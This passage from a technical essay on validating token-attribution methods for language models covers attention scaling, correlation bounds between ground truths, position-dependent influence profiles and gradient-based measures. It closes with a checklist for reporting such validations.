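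Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the theory by multiplying every attention update by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicting how much influence would move to or from the first and last 26 positions. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, and 20 of the measured changes had confidence intervals that excluded zero. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. In bloom-7b1, with attention scaled by 0.8, the theory predicted that the last 26 positions' share of influence would rise by 8.4 percentage points, but it rose by 2.3. This test leaves the text intact, but it uses gradients to measure influence, so it doesn't show that the same shifts would appear under blank-out.

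### Why correlations give a weaker guarantee

Many researchers score predictions by correlation instead of distance. They can't apply the same rule by treating one minus the correlation as a distance, because such a measure, based on the absolute correlation, does not satisfy the triangle inequality (Dubrovskiy, 2022, *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance*).

Suppose a prediction correlates at 0.6 with one ground truth, and the two ground truths correlate at 0.65, about as well as two random replacements of the same token agreed in the RIFT experiment. By a formula in *On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix* (2009), the prediction's correlation with the other ground truth lies within

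$$0.6 \times 0.65 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.65^2)} = 0.39 \pm 0.61$$

That is anywhere from about −0.22 to 1.00.

*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains this geometrically by treating a correlation as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 53 degrees and one of 0.65 to 49 degrees. If the prediction and the other ground truth lie on opposite sides of the shared ground truth, the angles add up to 103 degrees, which is a correlation of −0.22. If they lie on the same side, they are only 4 degrees apart and agree almost perfectly.

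| Agreement between the ground truths | Possible correlation with the other ground truth |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.22 to 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 to 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 to 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.71 |

If a prediction has a correlation of 0.6 with one ground truth, its correlation with the other is guaranteed to be positive only if the two ground truths correlate above 0.80 with each other. The bound applies to Spearman correlations because they are Pearson correlations between ranks. It also applies to correlations averaged over texts, if all three use the same texts and tokens and weight each text equally.

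The middle of the range, 0.39, is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *when is correlation transitive* adds that knowing what drives the correlations allows a better estimate. For example, if the prediction and one ground truth share an artifact that the other ground truth lacks, the score will probably fall below 0.39.

Comparing two predictions requires the ground truths to agree even more closely. *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions* (2014) derives a limit on how far a prediction's correlation with the ground truth can move when the ground truth changes. If the two ground truths correlate at $c$, it moves by at most $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, so one prediction's lead over another is certain to survive if it exceeds twice that amount. RIFT's lead of 0.50 over rollout in the 4-billion-parameter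 Qwen3 model would be guaranteed to hold under gradients only if gradients and replacements correlated above about 0.97, and the lead in fact vanished under gradients. Unless two ground truths are almost interchangeable, the analyst has to score every prediction against both.

### U-shaped averages and scattered tokens

The two main validations seem to give conflicting results on how a token's position affects its influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured mostly U-shaped profiles, with more influence at both ends of a text than in the middle. In the RIFT experiment, closeness to the answer correlated only weakly with measured influence (−0.19 to 0.12, depending on the dataset).

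Part of the difference comes from averaging. Suppose position changes a token's influence by about 0.1, while the token's meaning changes it by about 1.0, in either direction. Within one text, position explains about 1 percent of the variation. In an average over 1,000 texts, the effects of meaning mostly cancel, leaving about 0.03, and position explains about 90 percent of the variation. An averaged profile can therefore have a clear shape that is almost invisible in any single text.

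The choice of tokens also affects the result. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over every position, including the words just before the prediction. Jin and colleagues scored only their 12 chosen tokens, which in the synthetic prompts left out the question at the end. The records that held the answer could be almost anywhere in the prompt. In two-step prompts, where those records came right before the question, closeness correlated with influence at 0.50. The weak relation elsewhere is therefore partly due to how Jin and colleagues built the prompts. A rank correlation with distance would also miss a U shape, because it detects only a steady rise or fall.

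Both sets of measurements can be right, but they test different predictions. RIFT can find the source of an answer without predicting the average profile, and a theory of position bias can predict that profile without finding the source of an answer. Averaging largely cancels damage that varies from word to word but not damage that depends on position, so position-dependent artifacts matter more in a profile.

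### Whether gradients escape the problem

Gradients can be computed without altering the text, so they might seem a better ground truth than any removal operation. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) used them to test a prediction they call marginal attention. This is the attention a token receives, averaged over output positions and summed over all heads, with each head weighted by the size of the vector it writes from that token.

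Their ground truth is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every logit at every output position with respect to every input embedding. For each token, they add up the sizes of its effects on all the outputs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, marginal attention had an average Spearman correlation of 0.635 with this measure across 85 documents. Without the weighting, the correlation was 0.534. They removed the average effect of position before computing both figures, which also removed the pattern that Herasimchyk and colleagues predict.

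There is a good theoretical reason for the agreement. If the attention weights stay fixed, a head's contribution to the derivative is its attention weight times a fixed matrix, so summing weighted attention approximates the Jacobian as long as the heads don't cancel each other out. In four trained models, the combined contribution was at most 17 percent smaller than it would be if the heads were independent. But marginal attention then approximates a derivative, so we can't infer from its correlation of 0.635 with the Jacobian how well it would predict the effect of deleting or replacing a word.

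A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to an embedding, and almost no direction of change leads to another word. Training determines a model's outputs on real tokens but may constrain its slope between them much less, so gradients could have a similar out-of-distribution problem even when the text is unaltered. Integrated gradients cover a larger change, but their path from a blank input again passes through unfamiliar inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that different paths between the same two inputs divide the total effect differently among the features.

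Gradient influence can also be defined in several ways, each giving a different ground truth. *Jacobian Scopes* points out that most earlier gradient methods explain one number, such as a single logit. Maiorca and colleagues instead used all the logits at many positions. That takes too much compute to repeat for many models, so they compared 16 models using the gradient of the observed next token's log-probability. A model's scores correlated with the average of the other models' scores at 0.772 when they used the length of the gradient and at 0.657 when they multiplied the gradient by the embedding.

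Another of their results makes the 0.635 harder to interpret. They computed gradient influence for four Mamba models, which have no attention, and compared it with the average unweighted attention profile of 67 language models. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, only slightly below the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Attention may therefore be predicting much of the time which words matter to language models in general, rather than how one model processes a text. Scoring a prediction against another model's influence too would show how much of its success is specific to the model under study.

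Maiorca and colleagues also found that a repeatable measurement can be wrong for its purpose. To save memory on long texts, they used attention to decide how much stored text each attention head should keep. The heads' attention while a model first reads a text was stable across documents. But Qwen3-8B scored more than 30 points lower with allocations based on this measurement than with allocations based on attention while the model repeats the text, because the heads should keep what will be needed to answer later questions.

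### What a validation should report

Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat perturbation scores as complementary evidence because the scores depend on the replacement values, the regions removed and the order of removal. A reader can judge how far a result depends on these choices if the researchers report them.

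1. State whether the prediction concerns the response to an edit, the model's reliance on a token or the information in the data, and what people will use it for.
2. Describe the change to the input exactly, including what takes the token's place and whether other tokens move. Name the output, and say whether the scores are signed and how the tokens and texts were chosen. Shilpika and colleagues advise comparing methods only under identical perturbations.
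3. Give the agreement between repetitions, the number of repetitions and the resulting ceiling, with confidence intervals over texts.
4. Report at least one test for artifacts, such as the equal-sized random removals in ICE, a second removal operation or a planted cue.
5. Score every prediction against at least two ground truths, using the same texts, and report how far apart the ground truths are for each model. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates image explanations under two kinds of perturbation and measures how the choice changes the scores.
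6. Include simple baselines, such as a flat profile, distance from the answer or the measured influence of another model.
7. Say which leads hold under both ground truths, either because the researchers measured them or because a bound guarantees them. For any other lead, name the ground truth that produced it.
8. Publish the raw scores for each token and text, so that others can test a new prediction or change the output and the averaging without running the models again.
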